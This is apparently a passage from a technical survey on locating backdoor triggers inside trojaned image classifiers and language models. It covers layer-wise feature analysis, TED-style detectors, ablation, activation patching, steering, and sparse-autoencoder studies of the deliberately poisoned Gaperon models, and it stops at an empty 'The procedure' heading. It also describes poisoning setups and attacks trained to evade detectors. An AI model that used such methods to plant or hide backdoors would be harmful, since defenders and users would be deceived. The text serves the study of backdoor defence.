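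Comparing a clean network with a trojaned one requires a baseline, because separately trained networks differ anyway. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on different datasets had similar early layers but not similar later ones. A low CKA between the late layers of a clean and a trojaned network might therefore have little to do with the backdoor. Comparing two clean networks would show how much difference to expect. CKA is also computed over a batch of inputs, so it reveals little about any single one. *Inference Time Evidences of Adversarial Attacks for Forensic on Transformers* (2023) notes that researchers usually compute it over an entire test set. If the batch has far fewer inputs than the layer has neurons, even two unrelated sets of random activations score close to 1.

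Finally, a researcher can plot the activations at each layer. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects them onto the two directions in which they vary most. If a straight line separates clean from triggered inputs in the plot, a linear probe can separate them too, because the plot's axes are weighted sums of activations. A probe may also separate inputs that overlap in the plot, since the plot leaves out directions with little variance. t-SNE keeps close neighbors close and can reveal clusters that PCA misses, but it distorts the distances between clusters, so the width of a gap is a poor basis for comparing layers.

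### The critical layer

The best-known layer-by-layer comparison is in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li, 2023). Most detectors at the time looked only at the last feature layer, just before the fully connected layers. Jebreel and colleagues asked whether that was the best layer to use.

The experiments covered six attacks: BadNets with a 2-by-2-pixel square, Blended with faint random noise, WaNet, ISSBA, the input-aware attack and a label-consistent attack. The label-consistent attack adds the trigger only to training images that already belong to the target class, so no label looks wrong. The experiments used two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, and two datasets, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes).

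For each trojaned network, Jebreel and colleagues computed the target class's centroid at every layer from 10% of that class's clean test images. They then averaged the cosine similarity to the centroid for each of two groups of images that the network assigned to the target class: images that belonged to the class and triggered images.

The gap between the two averages widened with depth, peaked in the second half of the network and then narrowed. Jebreel and colleagues call the layer with the widest gap the critical layer. It sometimes came before the last feature layer. In MobileNetV2 trained on GTSRB with the BadNets patch, the two groups had become similar again by the last feature layer.

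A defender without triggered images can't measure this gap, so Jebreel and colleagues use clean images to estimate where it is. They average the clean similarities at each layer from the middle of the network onward. The layer where this average rises most over the previous layer is the layer of interest. In their plots, the critical layer was usually the layer of interest or one of the two layers before it. The one exception was WaNet on GTSRB and MobileNetV2.

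Here is the calculation for an invented network with ten layers:

| Layer | Clean similarity | Rise from layer before | Triggered similarity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | – | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The largest rise is at layer 9, so that is the layer of interest. The widest gap is at layer 8. To test an input, the defender adds its similarities at layers 7, 8 and 9. For clean images, the sum averages 0.75 + 0.81 + 0.93 = 2.49. If the standard deviation of these sums is 0.10, the paper's threshold of 2.5 standard deviations below the mean is 2.24. A typical triggered image scores 0.66 + 0.64 + 0.80 = 2.10, so the method flags it. A detector that used only layer 10 would probably miss it.

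With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method flagged an average of 98.09% of triggered images across the six attacks and 1.34% of clean ones. With MobileNetV2 on GTSRB, the figures were 100% (after rounding) and 5.92%. Most of this success came from the choice of layers. Against BadNets on GTSRB, the method caught 99.99% of triggered images using its chosen layers, but only 1.31% using the last feature layer. Activation clustering, an older detector that looks for two clusters within a class, improved from 0.3% to 96.32% when Jebreel and colleagues gave it the same chosen layers.

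Cosine similarity detected triggered images better than Euclidean distance did. Against the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, it caught 99.76% of them with 3.89% false positives, while Euclidean distance caught 70.84% with 4.69%. Jebreel and colleagues suggest that the direction of the activations matters more than their size.

### What the peak marks

The results don't show that these networks recognize their triggers in the second half. The algorithm finds the layer of interest without using any triggered images, and a clean network has such a layer too. The search also starts at the middle of the network, so it cannot return an early layer.

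The plotted gap compares clean and triggered images with different content. Suppose the target class is "airplane". The clean group is airplanes, while the triggered group is dogs, ships and frogs with a patch in the corner. As the network begins to sort images by class, dogs without a patch would also become less similar to the airplane centroid than airplanes are. Some of the gap, possibly most of it, is therefore the ordinary difference between dogs and airplanes. Plotting clean dogs as a third group would show how much, since any difference between clean and triggered dogs must come from the trigger.

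The peak is the point where clean images have moved toward their class and triggered images have not yet followed. Jebreel and colleagues explain it in much the same way, as a stage at which the backdoor has not yet activated. The narrowing that follows is more informative about the trigger, because the network must already have used the trigger in some form by the time triggered dogs start moving toward the airplane centroid. The network therefore recognizes the trigger no later than that layer, but could first do so much earlier.

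Detection results for single layers support this reading. Jebreel and colleagues ran their test on each layer of ResNet-18 separately, for two attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Layer | WaNet images flagged (%) | Input-aware images flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 19.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 34.03 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 6.44 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 30.49 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 61.09 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 78.65 |
| 7 | 68.82 | 88.81 |
| 8 | 98.08 | 99.65 |
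| 9 | 59.82 | 99.10 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 2.36 |

No layer flagged more than 2.3% of clean images. Both attacks were easiest to detect at layer 8, but 34% of the input-aware images were already flagged at layer 2. The input-aware trigger itself probably changed the representations detectably within the first two layers. Different image content is unlikely to be the reason, because the WaNet images also came from other classes and almost none of them were flagged before layer 7.

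The zeros for WaNet are harder to interpret because they could mean either that the early layers barely respond to the warp or that they respond in directions that don't change the similarity to the centroid. Distinguishing between these explanations would take something other than a centroid, such as a probe at layer 3. The zero at layer 10 shows that a zero doesn't rule out a response, because by then the network has certainly responded to the trigger.

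An attacker can also shrink the gap without weakening the backdoor. Jebreel and colleagues trained BadNets networks with an added penalty for any angle between triggered images and the target centroid. With the penalty at 90% of the training objective, the detector caught 94.20% of triggered images. At 91%, it caught only 24.20%, while the attack success rate stayed above 96%. Clean accuracy fell from about 90% to 80%, which a user would probably notice. Still, the size of the gap depends on both the trigger and how the attacker trained the network.

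### No single layer separates every attack

All the attacks in that study sent triggered images to a single target class. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) studied other labeling schemes in *FLARE*. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger moves each image to the next class, so triggered images of class 3 are classified as class 4. In an untargeted attack, the attacker only wants the answer to be wrong and gives the poisoned training images random labels.

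Hou and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with BadNets and WaNet triggers, at a poisoning rate of 10%. They made t-SNE plots of 2,000 training images at shallow, middle and deep layers. No layer consistently separated clean from triggered images. The two groups were distinct with the BadNets patch at shallow and middle layers, such as 6 and 10, in both the all-to-all and untargeted attacks. The separation faded in deeper layers for the all-to-all attack. Most layers showed no clear separation for WaNet's all-to-all attack.

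The fading probably comes from the labels. An all-to-all network has to spread triggered images over all ten classes by its last layer, so they mix with the clean images of those classes. The same patch can therefore give a different depth profile when the attacker changes only the labels. A study that compares a patch from one kind of attack with a warp from another can't attribute the difference in depth to the trigger.

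Hou and colleagues' results don't contradict the critical-layer finding, which Jebreel and colleagues reported only for attacks with one target class. They are also weaker evidence, because Hou and colleagues judged separation by eye from t-SNE plots, and groups that overlap in such a plot may still be separable. But the results suggest that relying on one layer is risky for a defender.

FLARE, a defense by Hou and colleagues, uses all the hidden layers. It takes the most unusual value from each feature map, joins these values into one vector per image and looks for a tight cluster of images. It drops some of the last layers when necessary, because clean images cluster by class there and a clean cluster could be mistaken for a poisoned one.

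### Following an input through the network

Newer detectors track how an input's representation changes from one layer to the next. Several of them build on Topological Evolution Dynamics, or TED. At each layer, TED sorts a set of clean reference images by their distance to the input and records the rank of the nearest one from the network's predicted class. A clean airplane image is close to other airplanes at every layer, so its ranks stay low. A dog image with a trigger that makes the network predict "airplane" starts near other dogs and ends near airplanes, so its rank starts high and falls.

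Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *TED-LaST*, add up these changes. If $K_\ell(x)$ is the rank at layer $\ell$ and the network has $N$ layers, the cumulative topological distance is

$$\mathrm{CTD}(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{N-1} \lvert K_{\ell+1}(x) - K_\ell(x)\rvert$$

A clean airplane image might have ranks of 2, 1, 1 and 1 at four layers, and a triggered dog image might have ranks of 40, 35, 12 and 1 (these numbers are also invented). The airplane's rank changes by a total of 1 across the layers, and the dog's by 5 + 23 + 11 = 39. Both have a rank of 1 at the last layer, so a detector that used only that layer would not distinguish them.

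Some attackers train the network to hide the path that triggered inputs take through its layers. In the Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch attacks, the attacker adds triggered images with correct labels to the training data, and trains the network on only parts of the trigger, saving the full trigger for the attack. Mo and colleagues counter this by comparing each input only with clean inputs of its predicted class and by giving some layers more weight. On CIFAR-10, these changes raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 69.4% to 93.7% for Adap-Blend and from 79.3% to 92.9% for Adap-Patch.

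TED-LaST gives a layer more weight when images of the predicted class form a distinct group there. Like Jebreel and colleagues' layer of interest, these weights mostly describe how the network separates its classes, so they are not a map of where the trigger acts.

In *TED++*, Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) plotted the path of triggered images across layers for a TrojanNN-style attack on ResNet-18. In the earliest of the four layers shown, clean and triggered images were mixed together. The triggered images then moved away from the region that clean images occupy, and finally rejoined it. This resembles the rise and fall that Jebreel and colleagues found, but both studies used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so the pattern may not hold for other networks or datasets.

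The drift also exposed a weakness in ranks. An image can be far from every clean image and still have an airplane as its nearest neighbor, which gives it the best possible rank. TED++ therefore estimates how far clean images spread at each layer and gives the worst possible rank to any image beyond that range. With only five clean images per class on CIFAR-10, it averaged an AUROC of 0.967 over nine attacks, compared with 0.830 for TED. It did worse than TED only on Blended and WaNet.

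Comparing layers is even simpler in a transformer, because they all have the same width. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) computes the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the next layer's, then looks for unusual sequences. The backdoor is an extra component that adds a vector to one intermediate layer when the trigger appears. A sudden change in direction could reveal where the attacker put the component, but it would not show where a network would learn to recognize a trigger from poisoned data.

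These detectors combine evidence from many layers to decide whether an input is suspicious, so a high score doesn't identify the layer where trigger recognition begins. Abbasi and colleagues write that such methods require a lot of computation and are sensitive to the choice of layers and distance measure, and that an attacker can try to make the signals at different layers unrelated.

### How far do harmless changes move an image?

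Even harmless changes to an image can move its representation further from the original's as depth increases. So if the distance between clean and triggered images grows steadily with depth, that alone does not show that the network is building up a response to the trigger.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, measured this for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Their measure, Perturbation Resistivity, is the cosine similarity between an image's representation and that of the same image after a small change $\delta$:

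$$\mathrm{PR}(x,\delta) = \cos\left(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\right)$$

A value of 1 means the change did not affect the representation's direction. Zhang and colleagues computed the average at every layer for slight noise, blur, color changes, a horizontal flip and a backdoor trigger. In the deeper layers, CLIP's values were much lower than those of a vision transformer trained only on clean ImageNet photographs, both for the harmless changes and for the trigger.

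The plotted CLIP, labeled "standard CLIP" in the text, was itself a trojaned model according to the captions. Blurring an image doesn't add the trigger, so the drift can't come from the backdoor firing, but the poisoned training might have made the model more sensitive in general. An untrojaned CLIP's accuracy is better evidence that it is sensitive too. It classified 62.01% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, but only 58.29% with a BadNets patch added and 54.16% with a blended pattern, even though it hadn't been trained to respond to either trigger.

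When an attack works, clean and triggered representations also have to be far apart at the last layers, because the network gives a clean image of a dog and its triggered copy different labels. Late divergence therefore shows that the attack succeeded, which the attack success rate already establishes.

The useful quantity is how much more the trigger moves an image than a harmless change of the same size does. If $\delta$ is such a change, a tester can compute this at each layer as

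$$r_\ell = \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h_\ell(T(x)) - h_\ell(x)\rVert}{\text{average of } \lVert h_\ell(x+\delta) - h_\ell(x)\rVert}$$

Dividing removes differences in scale between layers and any tendency of the network to amplify all small changes. The ratio might still exceed 1 in a clean network, because a bright patch and faint noise of equal size are different patterns. As with probes, the tester should therefore repeat the measurement on a clean network. If the ratio rises at layer 4 in the trojaned network but stays flat in the clean one, then layer 4 is where the trojaned network starts to respond differently to the trigger. Comparing activations cannot show whether the attack depends on that difference.

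## Ablating, patching and steering one layer at a time

A trigger can leave a clear trace at a layer without the attack depending on that trace. To test for dependence, a researcher has to change the layer's activations while the network runs and check how the output changes. Ablation removes a component's activations, activation patching replaces them with activations from another run, and steering adds a chosen vector to them.

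### Ablation

To ablate a component, such as the MLP in one layer:

1. Measure the ASR on triggered inputs and the accuracy on ordinary ones.
2. Overwrite the component's output with a fixed or random value every time the network runs.
3. Measure the ASR and the ordinary accuracy again.
4. Restore the component and repeat with the next one.

If the ASR falls and ordinary accuracy holds up, the attack depends on that component.

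Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Suppose a neuron has a value of 5 on ordinary inputs and 6 on triggered ones. Zeroing it removes 6, only 1 of which is due to the trigger, and later layers that normally receive about 5 now receive 0. Replacing it with the ordinary average of 5 removes only the 1 due to the trigger. The average should come from inputs without the trigger, since otherwise it includes some of the trigger's effect.

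Noise ablation uses random values, often in place of the trigger's embeddings. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a model can still recover the right answer with slightly less noise than usual.

In a transformer, ablating an MLP or attention block removes only what that block adds to the residual stream. A simple convolutional network has no residual stream, so all information about the image passes through every layer, and fixing a whole layer's output gives every image the same prediction. It makes more sense to ablate single neurons or channels in these networks.

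### Activation patching

Patching takes three runs. Their usual names are confusing for backdoors, because the "clean" run is the one that shows the behavior under study, here the one with the trigger.

1. In the clean run, the network processes a triggered input, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupt run, it processes the same input with the trigger destroyed, for example by noise.
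3. In the patched run, it processes the corrupt input again, but with one component's activation replaced by the saved one.

The result is usually a logit difference (LD), where a logit is the score that the network gives to a possible output before converting scores to probabilities. For Gaperon's French trigger, Kulumba and colleagues took the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. The recovery is the share of the lost difference that the patch brings back:

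$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}\times 100\%$$

In the 8-billion-parameter model, the median difference was about +5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise in its place. Restoring only the output of the MLP in layer 31 recovered about 62%, which corresponds to a patched difference of roughly 3.1:

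$$\frac{3.1-(-0.9)}{5.5-(-0.9)} = \frac{4.0}{6.4} \approx 62\%$$

A recovery of 0% means that the patch did nothing, and 100% means that it restored the behavior completely.

The method of corruption can change the apparent onset layer. When Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger with common English words instead of noise, the corrupt difference fell to −2.4. Recovery from the layer-31 MLP hardly changed, but restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 47% with the English words and only 1% with noise. They attribute this to noise damaging the other trigger positions so thoroughly that attention in layers 4 to 7 can't get usable information from them. If onset is defined as 40% recovery, it occurs by layer 3 with the English words and later with noise. The noise also made the model write repeated characters, bits of code or other nonsense in six of the ten cases they checked.

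Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found a similar problem when they looked for the layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL. Corrupting the subject of a sentence with noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak almost disappeared when they replaced the subject with a different one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. They recommend such swaps because the model then processes an ordinary sentence. The equivalent for a backdoor is a fake trigger, which Lasnier and colleagues used.

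### Necessary or sufficient

Copying a clean activation into a corrupt run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behavior. Ablating an activation, or replacing it in a clean run with its corrupt counterpart, tests whether it is necessary.

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain the difference between breaking a component and restoring it. If a backdoor fires only when component A detects one trigger word and component B detects another, breaking either one stops the attack, but restoring just one in a corrupt run has no effect. If A or B alone is enough, restoring either one brings the attack back, but breaking just one has no effect. A researcher who only broke components or only restored them, one at a time, would miss both A and B in one of these two cases.

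Showing that restoring a component is sufficient to bring back the attack doesn't reliably show where recognition begins. A component in layer 20 of the clean run has already received the results of all the earlier layers, so restoring it can bring back the attack even if those layers did most of the computation behind it. High recovery there shows that the signal has arrived by layer 20. To find where the signal came from, the researcher has to work backward through the layers or patch a single connection between two components (path patching).

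### Steering

Steering adds a vector $v$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to a layer's activations $x$:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

A common choice of steering vector is the average difference between triggered and clean activations, which Karayalçin and colleagues used in vision transformers. If adding the vector to a layer's activations on inputs without the trigger produces the attacker's output, the vector is sufficient at that layer. Subtracting it from the activations on triggered inputs tests whether it is necessary for the attack.

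The strength is a free choice, and a large enough vector will disrupt any network. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that ablation has the same problem, except that the researcher doesn't see the strength. They put all these interventions on one scale, using pairs of prompts with opposite answers. If an activation is $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on its partner, a dose $\lambda$ sets it to

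$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a+a'}{2} - \frac{\lambda}{2}(a'-a)$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two prompts, and −1 replaces it with its value on the other prompt. Suppose a neuron has a value of 6 with the trigger and 2 without it. Mean ablation with an average of 3 is then a dose of −0.5. Zero ablation is a dose of −2, which is twice as far from the midpoint as either of the neuron's actual values. Zero ablation may therefore apply very different doses to two layers.

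### When the test breaks something else

Early layers do basic processing that all later layers depend on. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP in GPT-2 strongly affects the output whatever the task. Zeroing such a layer will stop a backdoor, but only because it disrupts nearly everything the network does. The ASR alone can't distinguish this general damage from a specific effect on the backdoor. In an image classifier, the ASR can even rise to 100%, because a broken classifier may give every image the same label, and that label may happen to be the attacker's. Studies therefore have to report clean accuracy for an image network, or loss on ordinary text for a language model, beside the ASR. The risk is greatest with zero ablation, which *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for interpreting reward models, describes as outside the normal range of activations by construction.

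Patching can also produce negative effects that look like suppression. Kulumba and colleagues restored the output of one MLP at a time in corrupt runs, and for layers 5 to 30 this made the model's output 5 to 20% less French. They attribute this to a mismatch between the clean activation and the corrupt activations around it, which never occur together in an unpatched run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, gives the same warning and recommends combining patching with ablation and with control patches of unrelated activations.

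Some negative effects are real, though. GPT-2 small, for example, has attention heads that lower the score of the right answer in a task about names. Zhang and Nanda also found a head in its first layer that helps with this task but appeared to hurt when they corrupted the input with noise. The negative effect vanished when they swapped names instead. Repeating the test with another kind of corruption is therefore a way to distinguish real negative effects from those caused by the corruption method. Kulumba and colleagues did that for the MLP in layer 31 but not for the MLPs with negative effects, so the mismatch is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

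### When later layers compensate

Ablation can also make an important layer look unimportant. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that study at about 70% of the lost effect, so a component that had raised a logit by 10 would appear to contribute only 3. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found imperfect, noisy compensation in many later layers of several models, and its size varied from one attention head to another.

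When a researcher removes a signal, the output may fall by less than expected. Ahmad and colleagues argue for a simpler explanation than a backup that switches on when the original fails. If a later component always pushes against the signal in proportion to the signal's strength, removing the signal also removes that opposition.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They changed these neurons by different amounts and measured the contribution of 81 later directions. For 68 of them, the contribution reliably changed in proportion to the change in the neurons, with 52 opposing the signal and 16 reinforcing it. If a backup were switching on, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. None of the models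 had a backdoor, and the proportions may not hold elsewhere because the researchers had picked directions linked to words for true and false.

In a trojaned network, a small effect from ablating one layer is weak evidence that the layer doesn't matter. Ablating several layers together, or one layer at several strengths, is more informative.

### An early attempt with GPT-2

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, tried most of these methods on small models. They trained their toy models, which had three layers and 338,000 parameters, on strings of words without grammar. Each word was positive or negative (or neutral, in a second version) and was normally followed by a word of the same kind. In 3% of the training examples, negative words followed a particular positive word, which was the trigger.

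To measure the backdoor, Lamparth and Reuel gave the model a positive word and then the trigger, and computed the share of its ten highest-scoring next words that were negative. They then replaced the output of each module with its average over inputs without the trigger:

| Ablated module | Model with two kinds of word | Model with three kinds of word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Attention, layer 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
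| Attention, layer 2 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Attention, layer 3 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| MLP, layer 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MLP, layer 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MLP, layer 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Ablating any MLP removed the backdoor completely, so the test shows that MLPs matter but doesn't identify a particular layer. The zeros for attention in layer 1 mean little, because that ablation made the output incoherent. Ablating attention in layer 2 made the backdoor stronger, possibly because the attention heads there favor positive words.

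A different method, the logit lens, distinguished the MLPs. It applies the network's final output step to an earlier module's activations to see which words that module favors. In the model with three kinds of word, all ten words favored by the layer-1 MLP after the trigger were negative, compared with 75% for layer 3 and none for layer 2. The layer-2 MLP was necessary for the backdoor even though its own output did not favor negative words.

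Patching was inconclusive. Lamparth and Reuel took each module's average activation on pairs of ordinary positive words and inserted it into runs with the trigger. The share of negative words fell from 0.23 to between 0.00 and 0.03 whichever module they patched. They suspect that the inserted activations disrupted the model too much. They also tentatively suggest that the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 matter most, but those were the only two patches that left any negative words, which seems to be evidence against that reading.

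They then fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium (24 layers, 355 million parameters) to write abuse after a three-word phrase. They measured attack success rate (ASR) as the average probability of toxicity that a classifier gave to the output. It was only 0.29 with the trigger, against 0.03 without. Ablating the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered the ASR to between 0.13 and 0.19. Ablating the layer-1 MLP lowered it to 0.00, but ablating either module in that layer also broke the model's language. Ablating any single module after layer 8, a third of the way through the network, had no significant effect. Ablating the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together gave an ASR of 0.12, hardly lower than ablating the layer-3 MLP alone.

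To check the result, Lamparth and Reuel put simplified replacements for those two MLPs into the ablated model, which raised the ASR from 0.12 to 0.19. They also put such replacements into a GPT-2 Medium without a backdoor, which gave an ASR of 0.03, or 0.06 when they also altered the trigger words' embeddings. They conclude that the backdoor depends mainly on early MLPs together with the embeddings. The evidence that the embeddings matter is weak in GPT-2 Medium, where it rests on the increase from 0.03 to 0.06.

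Another of their experiments is a reason not to read too much into early layers. They froze one MLP while fine-tuning on the poisoned data, so the backdoor could not form there. Freezing layer 2 cut the ASR to 0.14, and freezing layer 22 cut it to 0.12. Although the finished backdoor used early MLPs, preventing changes late in the network weakened it about as much.

### The Gaperon models

The backdoors in the Gaperon models work reliably, which makes them easier to dissect, and their output is easier to score than abuse. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) released this family of French and English language models in *Gaperon* and planted the backdoors so that other researchers could study poisoning at a realistic scale. The models have 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters and were trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. Later papers call the smallest one Gaperon-1B.

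One three-word Latin phrase switches the output to French, and another switches it to German. For each language, Godey and colleagues added 25,600 poisoned texts to the training data, each consisting of an English passage, the trigger and a continuation in that language. Each text appeared once in training. For the 8B model, trigger tokens made up about one in four million training tokens.

On 1,000 new English texts, the triggers worked almost every time in the larger models:

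| Model | French trigger (%) | German trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 91.2 | 89.6 |
| 8B | 98.9 | 98.3 |
| 24B | 99.3 | 99.0 |

Scoring is easy because a program can identify the language of the output. The drawback is that these models write French anyway, and a backdoor for a behavior that safety training normally suppresses might work differently inside the model.

### Splitting activations into features

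Corrupting the last position of the prompt stops the French output, but Kulumba and colleagues found that it can also make the model write nonsense. Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for something smaller to remove. SAEs split an activation vector into many separate directions called features.

An SAE is a small network that works in two steps. It first turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $h_1, h_2, \dots$, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of fixed directions $d_j$, plus a constant:

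$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

Training rewards the SAE for reconstructing its input accurately and for using few features at a time. Researchers hope each feature will represent one recognizable thing, whereas a single neuron often responds to several. Antoun and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. In the 8B model, these SAEs had 32,768 or 131,072 features. In their main experiments, they raised the share of triggered examples in the SAE's training data from about 0.02% to 1%.

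They call a feature a detector if it is active at the last token of the trigger and inactive elsewhere. The comparison texts were 10,000 translation requests, to rule out features that merely track the output language, and 100,000 samples of pretraining text. The score is F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of activations that were on real triggers, with recall $R$, the share of triggers that the feature caught:

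$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A causal handle has to change what the model writes. Antoun and colleagues tested this in two ways, each on 100 prompts, with a language classifier scoring the result:

- For ablation, they replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, set up to ten of the best detectors to zero, and measured how far the share of French output fell on triggered prompts.
- For steering, they added a feature's direction to prompts without the trigger, at four strengths, and measured how often the model switched to French.

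An SAE never rebuilds the activations perfectly, and an inaccurate reconstruction can disable the backdoor by itself. The researchers therefore counted an ablation only if the model still switched language at least half the time with the reconstruction in place and no features removed. Two of the four residual-stream SAEs at layer 15 failed this check because their reconstructions alone stopped the French trigger from working at all.

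### Detectors that control nothing

At layer 15, halfway through the 8B model, features at all three sites detected the trigger perfectly or almost perfectly. Only those in the residual stream controlled it. Each entry here is the best result from four SAEs:

| Trigger | Activations | F1 | Switched by steering | Drop after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
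| French | MLP | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

The best values in a row can come from different SAEs, but the contrast also holds within individual SAEs. One residual-stream SAE had a detector with an F1 of 0.999. Steering with one of its features switched 89% of ordinary prompts to French, and ablating its selected features cut French output on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. Ablating the best single feature cut it by 67 points. An attention SAE had a detector with an F1 of 1, but ablating its features left French output at 97% or above.

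Intervening on the residual stream has an obvious advantage over intervening on the attention output at layer 15, which is only one addition to the stream. By that layer the trigger's signal has already reached the last position, so removing one block's contribution leaves the rest of the signal in place. Intervening on attention might work better in the early layers, where the model gathers the trigger. Antoun and colleagues trained attention and MLP SAEs only at layers 15 and 26 of the 8B model, so their results don't rule this out.

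The steering result is also less robust than the ablation result. Of the four residual-stream SAEs at layer 15, only one could steer the model into French. Another had an equally good detector and a valid ablation drop of 61 points, but steering with it worked only 4% of the time. A second type of SAE, trained on the same data, found perfect detectors for the French trigger but no feature useful for intervention. An intervention may therefore fail because of the SAE as much as the layer.

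German was easy to suppress but almost impossible to induce. Antoun and colleagues suggest this is because German made up less than 1% of the model's training data. But when they trained an SAE on data without triggers, one of its layer-15 features switched 93% of ordinary prompts to German, which counts against that explanation. A single direction can therefore make this model write German, and the SAEs trained on data with triggers apparently didn't isolate it.

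### Layer 31

At layer 31, the last in the 8B model, the residual stream contains the completed French conversion. The best French feature there was active on 95% of triggers, but only 19% of its activations were on triggers, for an F1 of 0.32. It most strongly promoted common French words such as articles and prepositions. Antoun and colleagues conclude that the feature tracks the output language the model has already selected.

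Neither intervention worked. Steering with the layer-31 features switched at most 3% of prompts, and ablating all three candidates raised French output from 71% to 77%. The problem was those features, not the layer, because the next word depends entirely on the final residual stream. Kulumba and colleagues stopped the French output by corrupting the whole last position at layer 31.

Gradient attribution, a popular shortcut, would have missed this. It uses the slope of the output to estimate the effect of removing a feature without removing it. It ranked the best layer-31 feature among the 20 most influential on 92% of prompts.

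### Where to read the trigger and where to switch it off

Antoun and colleagues also trained residual-stream SAEs at almost every layer of both models, again with extra triggered examples. In the 1B model, features detected the triggers well in the early and middle layers and less well in later ones. Ablation cut French output by at least 80 points at layers 2 to 8, while the largest cut for German was 68 points, at layer 11. Steering mostly failed, though it reached 26% for French at layer 11.

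In the 8B model, detection worked over a wider range of layers, and ablation was effective through much of the first half and middle of the network. Steering into French peaked at 54% in layer 22. That peak is not a reliable sign of the best layer, because all the SAEs in the sweep had 131,072 features, and a smaller SAE reached 89% at layer 15.

In the larger model, Antoun and colleagues found features that responded to both triggers at 13 of the 27 layers where they could make the comparison. In the 1B model, they found none at the 10 layers where they could. A feature that is equally active for both triggers can show that a trigger is present, but something else has to determine whether the output is French or German.

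The best layer for detecting a trigger is therefore not necessarily the best layer for disabling the backdoor. The clearest case is the German trigger in the 1B model, with SAEs trained on the ordinary pretraining mix. The best detector at layer 8 had an F1 of 0.85, but ablation there lowered German output by only 4 points. At layer 12, the best detector had an F1 of 0.25, but ablation lowered German output by 86 points.

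These rankings depend partly on how the SAEs were trained. For the French trigger at layer 8, ablation produced a drop of only 5 points with SAEs trained on the ordinary mix, but at least 80 points with SAEs trained on extra triggers. The classifier scored only the language of the output, so the drop doesn't show whether the model still wrote well or had kept its ordinary French. A defender would need to know both before removing anything.

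A defender usually doesn't know the trigger, so can't add examples of it to the SAE's training data. Antoun and colleagues simulated this by training SAEs on text without triggers, although they used the triggers to pick out features afterward. At layer 15 of the 8B model, detection was good, with a best F1 of 0.82 for French, but the best SAEs for steering disrupted the trigger too much for a valid ablation test. At layer 26, the best F1 for French was only 0.17, yet ablating residual-stream features cut French output from 75% to 39%.

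## Swapping layers between a clean and a trojaned network

A researcher who has a clean network with the same architecture as the trojaned one can replace the weights of one trojaned layer with the clean network's. If the attack then stops working, the backdoor probably depends on something that poisoned training stored in that layer. This method changes the network's weights, whereas ablation, patching and steering change its activations while it runs.

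This method, layer substitution, comes from federated learning, where many clients train copies of a shared model on their own data and a server averages their updates into the next version. A malicious client can add a backdoor to the shared model by poisoning its own data, so researchers wanted to know which layers of an update carry the backdoor.

### The procedure

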